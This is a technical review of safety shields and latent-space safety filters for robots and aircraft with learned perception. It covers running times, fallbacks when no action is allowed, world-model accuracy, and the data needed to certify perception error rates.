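These measured figures count stuck runs as safe, as the theorem does, but this can be misleading. On Obstacle with β = 0.95 and H = 25, the certificate is 0.277 and about 0.94 of the runs did not fail, but only 0.14 finished. If stuck runs counted as unsafe, the measured safety would be half the certified value. This does not contradict the theorem, but the certificate guarantees little to someone who needs the agent to reach its goal.

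### Running times

Scarbro and Mangal measured the average time each shield took per step on a 48-core server processor, excluding the controller and the simulation itself.

| Shield | TaxiNet | Obstacle | CartPole | Refuel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-belief | 0.009 ms | 0.032 ms | 0.032 ms | about 0.2 ms |
| Forward-sampling | 21 ms | 67 ms | 7 ms | 384 ms |
| Envelope | 83 ms | 643 ms | impractical | infeasible |

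The memoryless shield took about 0.002 ms on TaxiNet and CartPole and 0.1 ms on Refuel. The envelope shield was roughly 9,000 times slower than the single-belief shield on TaxiNet and 20,000 times slower on Obstacle. At 83 ms per step, the envelope shield could make about 12 decisions a second, which may be enough for a slow aircraft. At 643 ms per step, a car at 50 km/h would travel 9 metres before the shield checked its next action. These figures are averages, and a real controller would also need a limit on the slowest step.

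The practical limit on the number of states in these tests lies between Obstacle's 50 and CartPole's 82. Each step requires 32 linear programs on TaxiNet, 100 on Obstacle and 164 on CartPole, and each program also grows with the number of states.

The support-based shield is very fast at run time (0.001 ms on TaxiNet) because it does its main calculation beforehand. That calculation took Carr and colleagues six seconds for the original Refuel, but Scarbro and Mangal could not complete it for the modified version because the hidden variables produce too many possible supports. They regard the single-belief shield as the best lightweight choice and would reserve the envelope shield for small models or systems that make decisions infrequently.

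### When the shield allows nothing

The simulations ended as soon as an agent got stuck, but a real machine has to do something next. Scarbro and colleagues suggest that the aircraft could take another camera reading, go straight, halt or alert a human operator.

Păsăreanu and colleagues modelled the first of these options for TaxiNet. Their system checks the values inside the network for patterns associated with large errors, and 82% of the images pass. If an image fails, the system takes another. It aborts after a set number of consecutive failures (ten in the published model), though it could instead slow down or notify an operator. On the images that passed, accuracy rose from 70% to 76% for heading and from 62% to 66% for position. The calculated probability of an accident fell, and the aircraft hardly ever aborted.

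That last result depends on each new image having an independent chance of passing. Ten failures in a row then have a probability of about 1 in 30 million, but glare that spoils one image will probably spoil the next. Repeated readings are also risky for a shield that tracks beliefs, because it would count a repeated mistake as new evidence.

In *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026) describe a more elaborate plan for when no proposed action is acceptable. The robot first tries to brake with a manoeuvre that engineers have verified in advance. If necessary, it then backs up to the last position where it had an acceptable action, searches a larger set of actions, and finally asks a human to take over. Zhong and colleagues argue that developers should report how often a robot uses these fallbacks alongside its collision rate, because a robot that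 is safe only because it constantly stops is not useful.

A shield can also include a backup controller. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes replacing any unverified action with one from a controller already proved safe. If the agent starts in a state that this controller can handle, it always has a safe action available. However, the proof assumes that the state is known, and a shield that is stuck because of poor perception may be unable to determine whether the backup controller can handle the true state.

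How well the fallback works determines which shield is best. Let ρ be the share of stuck runs that would end in an accident. The total accident rate is then

failed runs + ρ · stuck runs.

If a fraction ρ of stuck runs would end badly, the accident rate on TaxiNet with random error rates is 25.5 + 21.5ρ percent for the envelope shield and 36 + ρ percent for the single-belief shield at β = 0.90. The envelope shield is the safer of the two when ρ is below about 0.51, and the single-belief shield is safer above that. When ρ is below about 0.24, the strictest memoryless shield has the lowest accident rate, but it completed no runs. The accident rate alone therefore can't settle the choice of shield, because it doesn't measure how many runs finish.

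In the separate conformal test, the conformal shield has the lowest accident rate when ρ is below about 0.49, and the single-belief shield has the lowest rate when ρ is higher. The envelope shield is never the best of the three. On Refuel, the memoryless shield is safest when ρ is above about 0.07. These boundaries are approximate because of sampling errors, and ρ would have to be measured for each machine.

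## Shields over learned latent states

The shields described so far work with quantities that a designer has named, such as an aircraft's heading or the presence of an obstacle. Some dangers are hard to describe this way. A robot that lifts an open bag of sweets may spill them, but it is hard to list the relevant states of a soft bag or calculate how they change when the robot pulls. A person can still easily tell from a photograph whether there are sweets on the table.

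A shield can use such judgements if it learns its own description of the world. A neural network called an encoder compresses each image into a list of numbers, the latent state. Another network learns from recorded runs how each action changes these numbers. The two networks form a world model, which the shield uses to simulate, or "imagine", what might happen next. The numbers have no assigned meanings, so there is no list of true states to compare them with and no observation model Z(o|s) to estimate.

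### Checking imagined futures

*Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (He, León and Belardinelli, 2021) introduced this approach as latent shielding. The paper adds a shield to Dreamer, a reinforcement learner that trains mostly inside its own world model.

Dreamer's latent state combines a running summary of earlier images and actions with a random sample that describes the present. When a new image is available, the encoder uses it to draw this sample. To look ahead, the world model draws the sample from the summary alone, so it can continue for many steps without images. He et al. added a classifier that labels each latent state safe or unsafe, trained on recorded steps in which the environment reported whether the agent had broken a rule.

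When the agent proposes an action, the shield simulates several futures that begin with that action and then follow the agent's policy. If the share of futures containing an unsafe state exceeds a limit, the shield tests other actions until one passes. If none passes, the agent takes a random action.

The check is also imprecise because it uses few samples. With 20 futures and a limit of 0.15, an action passes if at most three futures are unsafe. An action with a 25% risk according to the world model would therefore pass 23% of the time.

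He and colleagues tested the shield in a grid world where the agent sees an image of the grid and has to avoid red squares. After training, violations per episode fell from 2.25 to 0.30 on a fixed grid and from 33.7 to 4.5 on grids that varied. The improvement during training was proportionally smaller, from 2,306 violations to 1,262 on the fixed grid and from 15,309 to 14,018 on the varying ones. A shield with access to the simulator's program had no violations. The classifier needs examples of unsafe states before it can recognise them, and an untrained classifier might label everything unsafe and prevent exploration, so He and colleagues left the shield off at first and introduced it gradually.

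### A learned backup policy

Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the search for another action with a backup policy trained inside the world model to minimise the predicted cost of violations. They also increased the number of simulated futures to 512. Each lasts 15 steps, and learned estimates of later costs extend the check to 30 steps.

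The shield permits a risk of at most 10% over these 30 steps, but it subtracts 9 percentage points to allow for estimation error. The proposed action therefore passes only if at least 99% of the 512 futures are safe, so at most five may contain a violation. Otherwise the backup policy chooses the action, which the shield does not check.

This risk assumes that the agent keeps following its usual reward-seeking policy after the current action, whereas risk(s, a) assumes the safest possible behaviour. The check therefore better reflects what the agent will do if the shield doesn't intervene again, but it can reject an action that would have been safe if the agent had acted carefully afterwards.

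In five Atari games, the shield reduced violations during training by 21% to 97% compared with the same learner without a shield, and the best scores were similar or higher. However, Goodall and Belardinelli trained each agent only once per game. In the racing game Enduro, an unshielded agent of a different kind also had fewer violations than the shielded one (108,000 versus 132,147).

*Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2024) tests approximate model-based shielding on simulated robots that steer around hazards. The results varied widely between runs, probably because the task policy kept proposing a short route through a hazard while the backup policy kept braking. Penalising the task policy for predicted violations reduced this conflict. With this change, the shielded agent averaged 9,354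 violations over five runs in the simplest environment, compared with 24,996 for an agent trained with a penalty but no shield. Its reward was slightly lower (17.3 against 19.2). In a harder environment, the shielded agent had 29,720 violations against 52,157, but its reward was a third lower.

### How accurate the world model must be

Goodall and Belardinelli prove that the shield can estimate the agent's true risk to within ε, with confidence 1 − δ over the random choice of futures, if it samples at least

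m = (2/ε²) · ln(2/δ)

futures and the world model is accurate enough. In the 2023 version, the model's distribution over next states must be within ε/H of the true one in every state, where H is the number of steps ahead. The distance is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event.

With ε = 0.09 and H = 30, as in the Atari experiments, the one-step error can be at most 0.003, or 0.3 percentage points. The condition in the 2024 paper, which uses a different measure of distance, implies half that limit. By the formula, 512 futures give only 75% confidence in each check, and 95% confidence would require 911.

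Errors in the world model are a bigger problem than the limited number of sampled futures. If five of 512 futures are unsafe, a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval puts the risk inside the world model below about 2.3%, but the difference between the world model and the real world remains unknown. Goodall and Belardinelli call their assumption about this difference "quite strong" and suggest that it may need to hold only in the states that matter for safety.

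They also calculate how much experience would ensure the required accuracy if the agent could observe a finite set of states and count transitions. For a model with 16 states and three actions, keeping the error to at most 0.003 with 95% confidence takes about 215 million trials of each action in a single state. If only four next states are possible, the number falls to about 11 million. Similar results exist for some continuous systems. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) is based on Gaussian processes, statistical models that the 2024 theorem can cover.

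For images, another theorem connects errors in predicting the latent state to errors in predicting the true state. It assumes that the latent state preserves everything in the history that helps to identify the true state, and it needs a limit on the prediction error in every state. A low training loss does not guarantee either condition. Training reduces the difference between the latent state predicted without the next image and the one encoded from that image, but both come from the same learned model. If the encoder discards the temperature of a pan, the two can match perfectly while neither contains the temperature. The loss is also an average over recorded data, so it can be low even if the error is large in some states.

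### When failure is already inevitable

In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) built a shield that estimates whether any future behaviour could still prevent a failure. Roboticists call this kind of shield a safety filter.

For the bag of sweets, the encoder is DINOv2, a vision network that other researchers had trained on a large collection of images. It divides an image into 256 patches and describes each with 384 numbers. A second network predicts the next latent state from the previous three and the robot's actions. A small classifier then gives each latent state z a score ℓ(z), which should be positive if the image is safe and negative if it shows a spill.

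The shield combines these scores into a value:

V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max over a of V(z′)},

where z′ is the predicted latent state after action a. V(z) is the lowest score the robot will encounter if it acts as safely as possible from now on. Suppose the robot has jerked the bag upwards but nothing has fallen out yet, so ℓ(z) = 0.9. If even the best action leads to a state with a value of −0.4, then V(z) = −0.4 and a spill is inevitable.

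There are too many latent states to list in a table, so a reinforcement learner approximates V inside the world model. It also learns a fallback policy that chooses the action with the highest value. When a person or another policy proposes an action, the shield predicts the next latent state z′ and allows the action if V(z′) is above a threshold, which was 0.3 on the real robot. Otherwise, the fallback policy takes over.

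The learner uses a discounted version of the formula, with a factor g below 1:

V(z) = (1 − g) · ℓ(z) + g · min{ℓ(z), max over a of V(z′)}.

Discounting makes learning more stable but can hide a coming failure. With a discount factor of g = 0.95, a safety margin of ℓ(z) = 1 and a best next value of −0.05, the current state's value is still slightly positive (0.0025). Setting the safety threshold above zero provides some protection against this.

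In a simulation of a car avoiding a round obstacle, where the exact answer is known, the image-based fallback kept the car safe from 240 of 250 starting positions, compared with 246 for a version that received the true state. In a simulated task where a robot lifts a block from between two others, the shield reduced the share of runs in which a neighbouring block fell from 36% to 20%.

For the bag-lifting task, Nakamura and colleagues recorded 1,300 runs, including 150 in which the robot spilled sweets, and labelled the images by hand. They then tested the shield on a policy that had learned to lift the bag by the wrong end. The policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the shield and in four with it, and three of those four spills were a single sweet.

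The shield also worked with bags of other colours and on a black tablecloth, but it failed with two types of M&M's, whose bags are stiffer. In one case it intervened before the spill but could not prevent it. The encoder may have recognised the new bags as similar objects, but the world model had learned only how the original bag moves. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no formal guarantee, because the world model, the classifier and the value function may all be wrong, and nobody has worked out how their errors combine.

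### Treating unfamiliar situations as unsafe

A world model can make a dangerous action look safe if its training data contain nothing similar. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a simulated car that drives into a forbidden area missing from the data. The world model predicts that the car will suddenly jump to a safe position, so the shield does not intervene.

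Seo and colleagues train several networks to predict the next latent state and measure how much the networks disagree. This disagreement, u, is the entropy of the networks' combined prediction minus the average entropy of their individual predictions. If every network predicts the same distribution, such as even odds for a coin toss, the two terms cancel and u is zero. If each network confidently predicts a different state, u is large.

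A conformal threshold on uncertainty scores separates familiar transitions from unfamiliar ones. Each held-out run has a value that all but a small, chosen share of its scores stay below, and the threshold is a high quantile of these values. With probability at least 1 − α, a new run from the same distribution will have no more than the chosen share of its scores above the threshold.

This guarantee limits false alarms in familiar situations, but it doesn't limit how many unfamiliar situations the shield will miss, because the calibration data contain none.

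The shield treats any transition above the threshold as a failure, so the fallback policy learns to avoid both known dangers and unfamiliar situations. In the car simulation, with training data from safe runs only, the shield recognised 95% of the unsafe states. A method that checked only whether the predicted latent state looked familiar recognised 56%, because a false prediction can look like an ordinary safe state. Raising the threshold by 0.3 reduced the share recognised to 43%.

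The following results come from 1,000 starting positions in a simulated task where a robot pulls the middle block from a stack of three.

| Shield | Failed | Succeeded | Did not finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 58% | 1% |
| Known failures only | 30% | 68% | 1% |
| Known failures and disagreement | 20% | 72% | 8% |
| Known failures and total uncertainty | 18% | 54% | 28% |

The last version also counted randomness that all the networks predicted, which made the robot much more likely to run out of time. Its failure rate is close to that of the disagreement-based version, so the results don't show which is safer. Seo and colleagues caution that predictions can be wrong even in situations the method classifies as familiar.

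### Dangers the camera cannot see

Disagreement between networks may not reveal a danger that is missing from the latent state. Suppose an opaque bottle is full in half of the training runs and empty in the rest. Every network may correctly predict a 50% chance of a spill when the robot tips it. Their disagreement, u, is then zero, even though the latent state doesn't show whether this bottle is full.

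A belief-tracking shield could handle this case if its designer had included "full" and "empty" as states, because it would give each a probability of 0.5 and block the pour. A designer can also forget a relevant state, but someone might notice the omission by reading the list of states, and a latent state has no such list.

Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) studied such hidden dangers with a real robot in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* In one task, the robot had to lift a pan of wax off a hotplate before the wax exceeded 72°C. A shield trained with ordinary colour images failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials. With an infrared camera added, the shield lifted it every time.

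To detect the problem in advance, Kim and colleagues estimate how much of the uncertainty about the safety label an image removes. The measure is

[H(Y) − H(Y|X)] / H(Y),

where Y is the label, X is the encoded image and H here means entropy. It is 0 if the image reveals nothing about safety and 1 if it settles the question. It was 0.22 for colour images and 0.80 for infrared. Ordinary accuracy hid most of this difference (87% against 97%), since most images were safe and a classifier could do well by usually predicting "safe".

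The estimate is a lower bound based on a simple classifier, so a low value may also mean that the classifier missed information that was there. Computing the estimate also requires correct labels. In the wax task these came from the infrared camera, so the test could not have revealed a danger that nobody had thought to measure.

Kim and colleagues then trained a world model to predict infrared images from colour images alone. Its shield lifted the pan in all 20 trials, although the measure remained low at 0.15. The robot had learned that lifting the pan prevents overheating, but it still couldn't judge the temperature. This shield intervened earlier on average than the one with infrared input, and at much more variable temperatures.

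In another task, the robot held an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. The images showed a spill clearly once it had happened, so the measure was 0.96. But the world model gave a spill probability below 0.2 to more than half of the movements that caused a spill. When the model also received data from a touch sensor, it made this mistake only once in 50 trials.

They used 50 recorded spills to set a conformal threshold meant to allow at most 12% of spills. The table shows how often the robot poured with this threshold in 50 trials for each kind of bottle.

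| Sensors | Full bottle (unsafe) | Empty bottle (safe) |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 14% | 18% |
| Camera and touch | 14% | 60% |

Both shields came close to the target, but the camera-only shield did so by blocking most pours, whether or not the bottle was full. Calibration limited the number of spills but did not give the robot the missing information.

### Learned beliefs with error bounds

An agent can also maintain an explicit belief, which is a probability distribution over learned latent states. In *The Wasserstein Believer*, Avalos, Delgrange and colleagues (2023) train one network to model the environment and another to update this belief, which the agent uses to choose actions. The method comes with a bound on the errors that learning introduces, but it is not a shield.

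The bound limits the average difference between the agent's expected reward in the real environment and in the learned model. It adds up the errors in predicting rewards, transitions and observations and in updating the belief, then multiplies them by factors that grow as the agent looks further ahead. With rewards of at most 1 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, an average transition error of 0.001 contributes

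0.99 × 100 × 0.001 / (1 − 0.99) = 9.9

to the bound.

This bound could in principle become a safety guarantee, because if the reward is 1 when the agent first fails and 0 otherwise, the expected reward is the probability of failure, with later failures counting less. But an estimate of a probability can't be off by more than 1, so an error bound of 9.9 is useless. Reducing the transition error's contribution to 0.1 would require a transition error of about 0.00001.

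Estimating the errors requires knowing the true state during training, which a simulator or extra laboratory sensors can provide. The bound also averages over the situations the agent encounters under its current policy, so adding a shield afterwards could invalidate the bound through closed-loop shift. Avalos and colleagues tested the method on small problems, such as remembering a playing card from eight steps earlier, and note that large images may require too much computation.

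### What the designer has to supply

The two approaches need different kinds of knowledge.

| | Named states | Latent states |
|---|---|---|
| State | A list written by the designer | Learned from images |
| Dynamics | Usually a known model | Learned from recorded runs |
| Image labels | The true state | Safe or unsafe |
| Examples of failure | Not needed if the model covers them | Usually needed |

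Labelling an image safe or unsafe is much easier than recording which of 15 positions and headings an aircraft is in, but someone usually has to let the machine fail to collect the unsafe examples. Seo and colleagues tried to avoid this in the block-pulling task by training only on successful runs and treating everything else as unfamiliar. The robot trained this way failed in 28% of runs, compared with 20% when the data included failures.

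Safety rules are also harder to change than with named states, where a designer can mark another state as unsafe and recalculate the shield. Nakamura and colleagues' shield would need new labels, a new classifier and a new value function. Its labels describe single moments, so they can't directly express a rule such as "do not open the valve until the pump has stopped". *RECREG* (2026) concerns shields for regular safety properties, which include such rules.

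## How much safety finite data can certify

A certificate for a shield with learned perception might guarantee, with 95% confidence, that at least 99% of runs will stay safe, provided that the model of the aircraft's motion is correct and the camera works as it did during testing. The 99% is a lower bound on the share of safe runs, and the 95% is the confidence that this bound holds if both assumptions are true. The certificate doesn't give a probability that the assumptions are true.

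### Confidence, run probability and assumptions

As in the (βγ)^H theorem of Scarbro and Mangal, the 95% refers to the choice of calibration data and the 99% to the runs of one shield. The difference matters if a manufacturer installs one shield in 1,000 aircraft, because bad luck during a run affects one aircraft, while an unrepresentative set of calibration images affects all of them.

Even when a test has 95% confidence, the share of passing systems that are good enough can be well below 95%. Berk, Kroll and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors*, consider a case where only 20% of the systems tested meet the safety target and half of those pass. Of 1,000 systems, 200 meet the target and 100 of these pass. If the other 800 only just miss the target, about 5% of them, or 40, pass by luck. So 40 of the 140 approved systems,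 or 29%, fall short.

The proviso covers every assumption in the proof. Scarbro and Mangal's assumptions include known transition probabilities, a complete list of unsafe states, an observation model Z(o|s) that stays the same after testing, and a finite set of states. A real aircraft moves continuously, so someone has to show separately that the finite model covers its motion. Scarbro and Mangal suggest allowing for the resulting error in γ but do not work out how. Extra calibration images do not make any of these assumptions more likely to be true.

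### The size of an error-free test

Suppose a network makes a dangerous error with probability ε on each independent test image. The probability of seeing no errors in n images is (1 − ε)^n. An error-free test rules out error rates of ε or more at confidence 1 − δ if this probability is at most δ, which requires

n ≥ ln(1/δ) / (−ln(1 − ε)) ≈ ln(1/δ) / ε.

At 95% confidence, ln(1/δ) is about 3, so the test needs roughly 3/ε images.

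| Error rate to rule out | Images for 95% confidence | Images for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 460,515 |

Raising the confidence from 95% to 99% takes about 1.5 times as many images, while certifying an error rate ten times lower takes ten times as many.

A network also has to be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing. If its error rate is exactly 0.001%, it passes the 95% test only 5% of the time. At a tenth of that rate, it passes 74% of the time. Engineers can plan a test that allows one error, but that test needs about 474,000 images instead of 300,000.

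### Long runs and many states

Suppose any dangerous error can end a run in disaster, and the total risk over 1,000 steps must stay below 1%. By the union bound, a rate of 10⁻⁵ dangerous errors per step is low enough, so the engineers need about 300,000 error-free images to certify this rate. Assuming that errors at different steps are independent raises the permitted rate only to 1.005 × 10⁻⁵.

TaxiNet misjudges the heading in 30% of its test images, so it could never pass such a test. A shield for it has to leave enough margin that most single errors do no harm. The arithmetic then applies to the combinations of errors that exceed that margin.

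Bounding each state separately requires even more images, and it is necessary when a new shield may change how often the aircraft visits each state. The table shows the data needed to establish a limit of 10⁻⁵ per image, or 1% per run, at 95% confidence.

| What the engineers bound | Error-free data required |
|---|---|
| One error rate, averaged over all states | 300,000 images |
| A separate rate for each of 15 states | 8.6 million images |
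| Each entry in a table of 16 states and 16 outputs | 14.8 million images |
| The share of 1,000-step runs that contain an error | 299 runs |

Testing 299 whole runs of 1,000 steps uses 299,000 images, almost as many as the 300,000 that the first row requires. The advantage is that only the runs must be independent of one another, so images within a run can be similar, whereas the first row requires every image to be independent. The bound also covers all the states that the runs visit, so the engineers do not have to divide the confidence among them. However, the result applies only to the policy and shield that produced the runs.

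Even this reduction is not enough for some targets. Berk and colleagues mention a goal of less than one safety-relevant perception error in 100 million hours of driving. Demonstrating this with 95% confidence would take 300 million hours without such an error, or 1,000 cars driving day and night for 34 years.

Combining sensors can reduce the testing needed. If three sensors make errors independently and the car follows the majority, the car is wrong only when at least two sensors are. The probability of this stays below 10⁻⁵ if each sensor's error rate is at most about 0.18%, which takes about 2,240 error-free tests per sensor to establish. Berk and colleagues conclude that such testing is feasible if the sensors' errors are only weakly dependent.

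But suppose 1% of each sensor's errors come from a cause that affects all three at once, such as fog. These shared errors alone have a rate of 1.8 × 10⁻⁵, which exceeds the limit. Ruling them out directly takes another 300,000 tests with all three sensors running together.

### Errors that persist from one image to the next

Consecutive images share the same light, weather and background, so a network that misreads one image will often misread the next. Berk and colleagues give the examples of a low sun that blinds a camera, a gust of heavy rain, and an object that reflects little light. These conditions typically last a few seconds. Conditions that change more slowly, such as the general weather, raise or lower the error rate for minutes or hours.

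The cause of perception errors determines how much they depend on one another. *The missing link* (2021), which develops a structured safety argument for perception in automated driving, considers a car that repeatedly misjudges an oncoming vehicle's position, and therefore its speed, before turning left. If rain interferes with the sensor, the paper treats the errors as independent given that it is raining. If the oncoming vehicle's surface reflects the signal poorly, the error lasts as long as that vehicle is in view.

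Suppose errors come in bursts that last ten images on average. If 300,000 consecutive images contain no errors, the engineers can conclude that bursts begin less than once in 100,000 images. Because each burst contains about ten errors, the data rule out only error rates above 10⁻⁴, not 10⁻⁵. Bursts make little difference to a shield that fails at the first error, since a run of 1,000 steps still has only about a 1% chance of encountering one. They matter much more for a shield that tracks a belief.

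In the earlier example, the aircraft is at the far left of the taxiway. The network outputs "far right" for 90% of far-right images and 5% of far-left ones. After earlier images, the shield's belief is 0.99 in far left and 0.01 in far right. The camera then takes five nearly identical images in quick succession, and glare makes the network output "far right" for all of them. Each time, an ordinary Bayes update multiplies the odds of far right by 0.90/0.05 = 18. But if the glare is certain to affect all five images in the same way, they contain no more information than one image.

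| Misleading images | Belief in far right if the shield treats them as independent | Correct belief in far right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 0.154 | 0.154 |
| 2 | 0.766 | 0.154 |
| 3 | 0.983 | 0.154 |
| 5 | 0.99995 | 0.154 |

With a threshold of β = 0.95, the shield allows a left turn after the third image, although the correct probability that the aircraft is at the far left is still 0.846. The turn would probably take the aircraft off the taxiway.

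Intervals on the error rates barely help. Suppose the shield assumes the network outputs "far right" for at least 85% of far-right images and at most 10% of far-left ones. Its lowest belief in far right is 0.861 after three images and 0.981 after four, so the intervals delay the dangerous turn by only one image.

A designer could let the shield update its belief only once for each group of similar images, but this also discards some real evidence. The designer could instead add a hidden variable to each state that records whether there is glare. This doubles the number of states and requires an estimate of how long glare lasts. That estimate requires labelled sequences, because a confusion matrix built from separate images has no information about duration.

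Long lapses also matter for a system that simply reacts to what it detects. In driving simulations, *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) found that collisions depended much more on how long each lapse in detecting the vehicle ahead lasted than on the overall detection rate. A car with a low detection rate could still avoid a collision if each lapse was short.

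*Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) reports similar results for a car on a highway. When the car failed to detect the vehicle ahead for more than 0.4 seconds, it began braking 0.6 seconds late on average, and 27.3% of runs ended in a collision. The crashes happened after the vehicle ahead reappeared, because the controller treated it as newly detected.

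For a sensor that takes 20 readings a second, 0.4 seconds is eight readings. If the sensor misses the vehicle in 1% of readings and the misses are independent, the probability of eight misses in a row is 10⁻¹⁶. If the overall miss rate is still 1% but each miss is followed by another with probability 0.8, the probability of eight in a row is 0.01 × 0.8⁷, or about 0.2%.

Neither study establishes how common such lapses are in ordinary driving. Berk and colleagues base their argument on how sensors work, and their case study uses synthetic data. There are strong reasons to expect persistent errors, but a designer would still have to measure how long they last for a particular camera and network.

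### What intervals absorb when conditions change

Scarbro and Mangal say their intervals guard against deployment shift as far as is feasible. They use "deployment shift" broadly, to include the ordinary difference between an error rate measured on a finite test set and the true rate, which is what the intervals are designed to handle. The intervals also cover a real change in Z(o|s), but only if every changed rate stays inside its interval.

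Guarantees based on less data leave more room for error rates to change after testing. For a confusion that never occurred in testing, the taxiing model's upper limit on the error rate was 8.8% with 100 images per state and 0.9% with 1,000. Suppose a dirty lens then raises the true rate to 2%. The guarantee based on 100 images still covers this confusion, but the stronger guarantee based on 1,000 images does not.

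Engineers who expect conditions to change can widen the intervals, but the extra width is a judgement about future conditions, and the confidence 1 − δ does not apply to it. If the change is large, an interval wide enough to cover it would be too wide to be useful. In the comparison of taxiway images described earlier, one confusion rose from 4% of bright images to 55% of dark ones. An interval calculated from the bright images would have ended at about 7%.

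A network's uncertainty estimates are not a reliable warning. Scarbro and Mangal cite a 2019 study by Ovadia and colleagues as evidence that such estimates can become less accurate when the data change. A temperature fitted to the old images corrects the network's average confidence on those images, but the correction is not guaranteed to suit new ones.

### Checking an old model against new data

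To check whether old intervals still apply, Peper and colleagues build an interval model from the original data and use PRISM to find the lowest probability of success the model allows. They then examine labelled data from the new environment one state at a time.

For each state, they start with a prior that treats every possible set of output probabilities as equally likely, and update it with the new counts. They then draw many sets of probabilities from the updated distribution, and use the share that falls entirely within the old intervals as the probability that the old model still describes the network in that state.

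Suppose there are only two outputs, correct and wrong, and the old interval for the error rate runs from 0 to 8.8%. Ten new images without an error give a 64% probability that the rate is still in the interval. A hundred images without an error raise this to 99.99%. If 10 of the 100 outputs are wrong, the probability is 28%. The method gives engineers a probability they can weigh against the effort of collecting more data, whereas a test would only accept or reject the old model.

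Peper and colleagues tested it on a simulated agent that moves towards a target whose position it can only estimate. They divided the area into 576 cells and collected 200 estimates in each. In four datasets from unchanged conditions, the probability that the model still applied was between 0.65 and 0.78. In ten environments where they added a constant error to the estimates, that probability was zero.

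The separation is perfect, but the shifts were large. The agent always succeeded in unchanged conditions, but only 50.5% of the time in the mildest of the ten shifted environments. Peper and colleagues excluded smaller shifts, where engineers would most need the method, because they could not be certain whether the old model still covered them. The test also used artificial noise, not a camera. Their second system, a version of Mountain Car, uses images, but they checked it only under the original conditions.

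The guarantee requires the old intervals to hold in every state, but the published figures are medians across states. Peper and colleagues chose the median because some states have few new data points, which would make the lowest value misleadingly small. A median of 0.78 means only that half of the states score at least that high. If glare affected a tenth of a taxiway, the median might not change.

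Even if each of the 576 states independently had a 99.9% probability of matching the old model, the probability that all of them matched would be only 56%.

The original intervals have a similar weakness. The published algorithm divides the permitted error probability δ among the possible outputs in a state, but not among the states. The Mountain Car model has 1,008 cells, 11 possible outputs and 100 images per cell. At δ = 0.05, an output that occurs in none of a cell's images would have an upper limit of 5.9%. Dividing δ among the cells as well would raise the limit to 12.2%. Without this correction, the union bound does not establish 95% confidence in the whole model.

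Checking also takes about as much data as the original certificate did. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error after the error rate has risen from zero to 2%, engineers need 149 labelled images of the affected state. If the rate has risen only to 10⁻⁵, they need 300,000. A small shift can therefore go unnoticed for a long time, yet may be enough to break the guarantee over a run of many steps.

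### Learning the dynamics as well

All these calculations assume that the transition probabilities are known. Brorholt and colleagues drop this assumption but still require that the agent sees its true state and that the designer knows which transitions are possible. Their adaptive shield counts how often each transition occurs while the agent trains, turns the counts into intervals for the transition probabilities, and recalculates the allowed actions every 1,000 episodes.

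A cautious shield uses the worst probabilities in the intervals, and an optimistic shield uses the best. If an action's risk is between 10% and 30% and the limit λ is 20%, the cautious shield blocks the action and the optimistic one allows it. The cautious shield can't distinguish a dangerous action from one the agent has rarely tried, so it may prevent the agent from ever collecting the data that would show the action to be safe. To avoid this, the agent ignores the shield with probability 0.05 at each step and picks at random from all actions. Over 100 steps, it has a 99.4% chance of doing so at least once.

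Brorholt and colleagues compare several ways of estimating the intervals, and only one offers a guarantee from finite data. It uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an observed frequency is likely to be from the true probability. After n trials of an action, the interval extends on each side of the observed frequency by

√(ln(2/e) / (2n)),

where e is the probability that the interval misses the true value. The taxiing model has 15 states, three commands and three possible outcomes for each command, which makes 135 transition probabilities. To estimate all of them to within 0.01 at 95% confidence, the aircraft would have to try each command about 43,000 times in every state, or 1.9 million times in all. An accuracy of 0.001 would take 100 times as many trials.

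These errors accumulate over a run. Suppose the estimated probability of staying safe is γ = 0.999 per step, but the true value could be 0.01 lower. Even with perfect perception, the guaranteed probability of staying safe for 100 steps falls from 0.90 to 0.33.

The default method needs less data, but its intervals are guaranteed to be accurate only as the number of trials approaches infinity. It worked well in several of the five test environments. In one, where the agent collects rewards near a gravity well, the final policy was unsafe in 99.2% of episodes without a shield and in about 4% with the adaptive shield. In an aircraft collision-avoidance task, however, the final policy was unsafe in 8.3% of episodes with the shield, although λ was 0.05. In that task, the shield mostly relied on the fallback described in the first section.

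More frequent shield updates made the aircraft less safe. Its policy was unsafe in 12.9% of episodes when the shield was updated every 250 episodes, and in 7.0% when it was updated every 2,000. Brorholt and colleagues observe that a cautious shield can keep the agent on the first tolerable route it finds, because the intervals for that route are narrower than those for better but less familiar routes. Early updates may strengthen this effect.

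The results also depend on how far ahead the shield looks. In an environment where the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but risky one, the final policy was unsafe in 40.1% of episodes with every tested lookahead of 75 steps or fewer, and in none with 100 or more.

If engineers have to learn both the dynamics and the observation model, the confidence levels combine by the union bound. If each model holds with 95% confidence, both hold with at least 90% confidence. To adapt the belief envelope, engineers could add a variable to the linear programs for each transition, representing the probability that the aircraft was in s and moved to s′, with limits taken from the interval for T(s, a, s′). The envelope would be wider and slower to calculate, but it would still contain every belief consistent with the two models.

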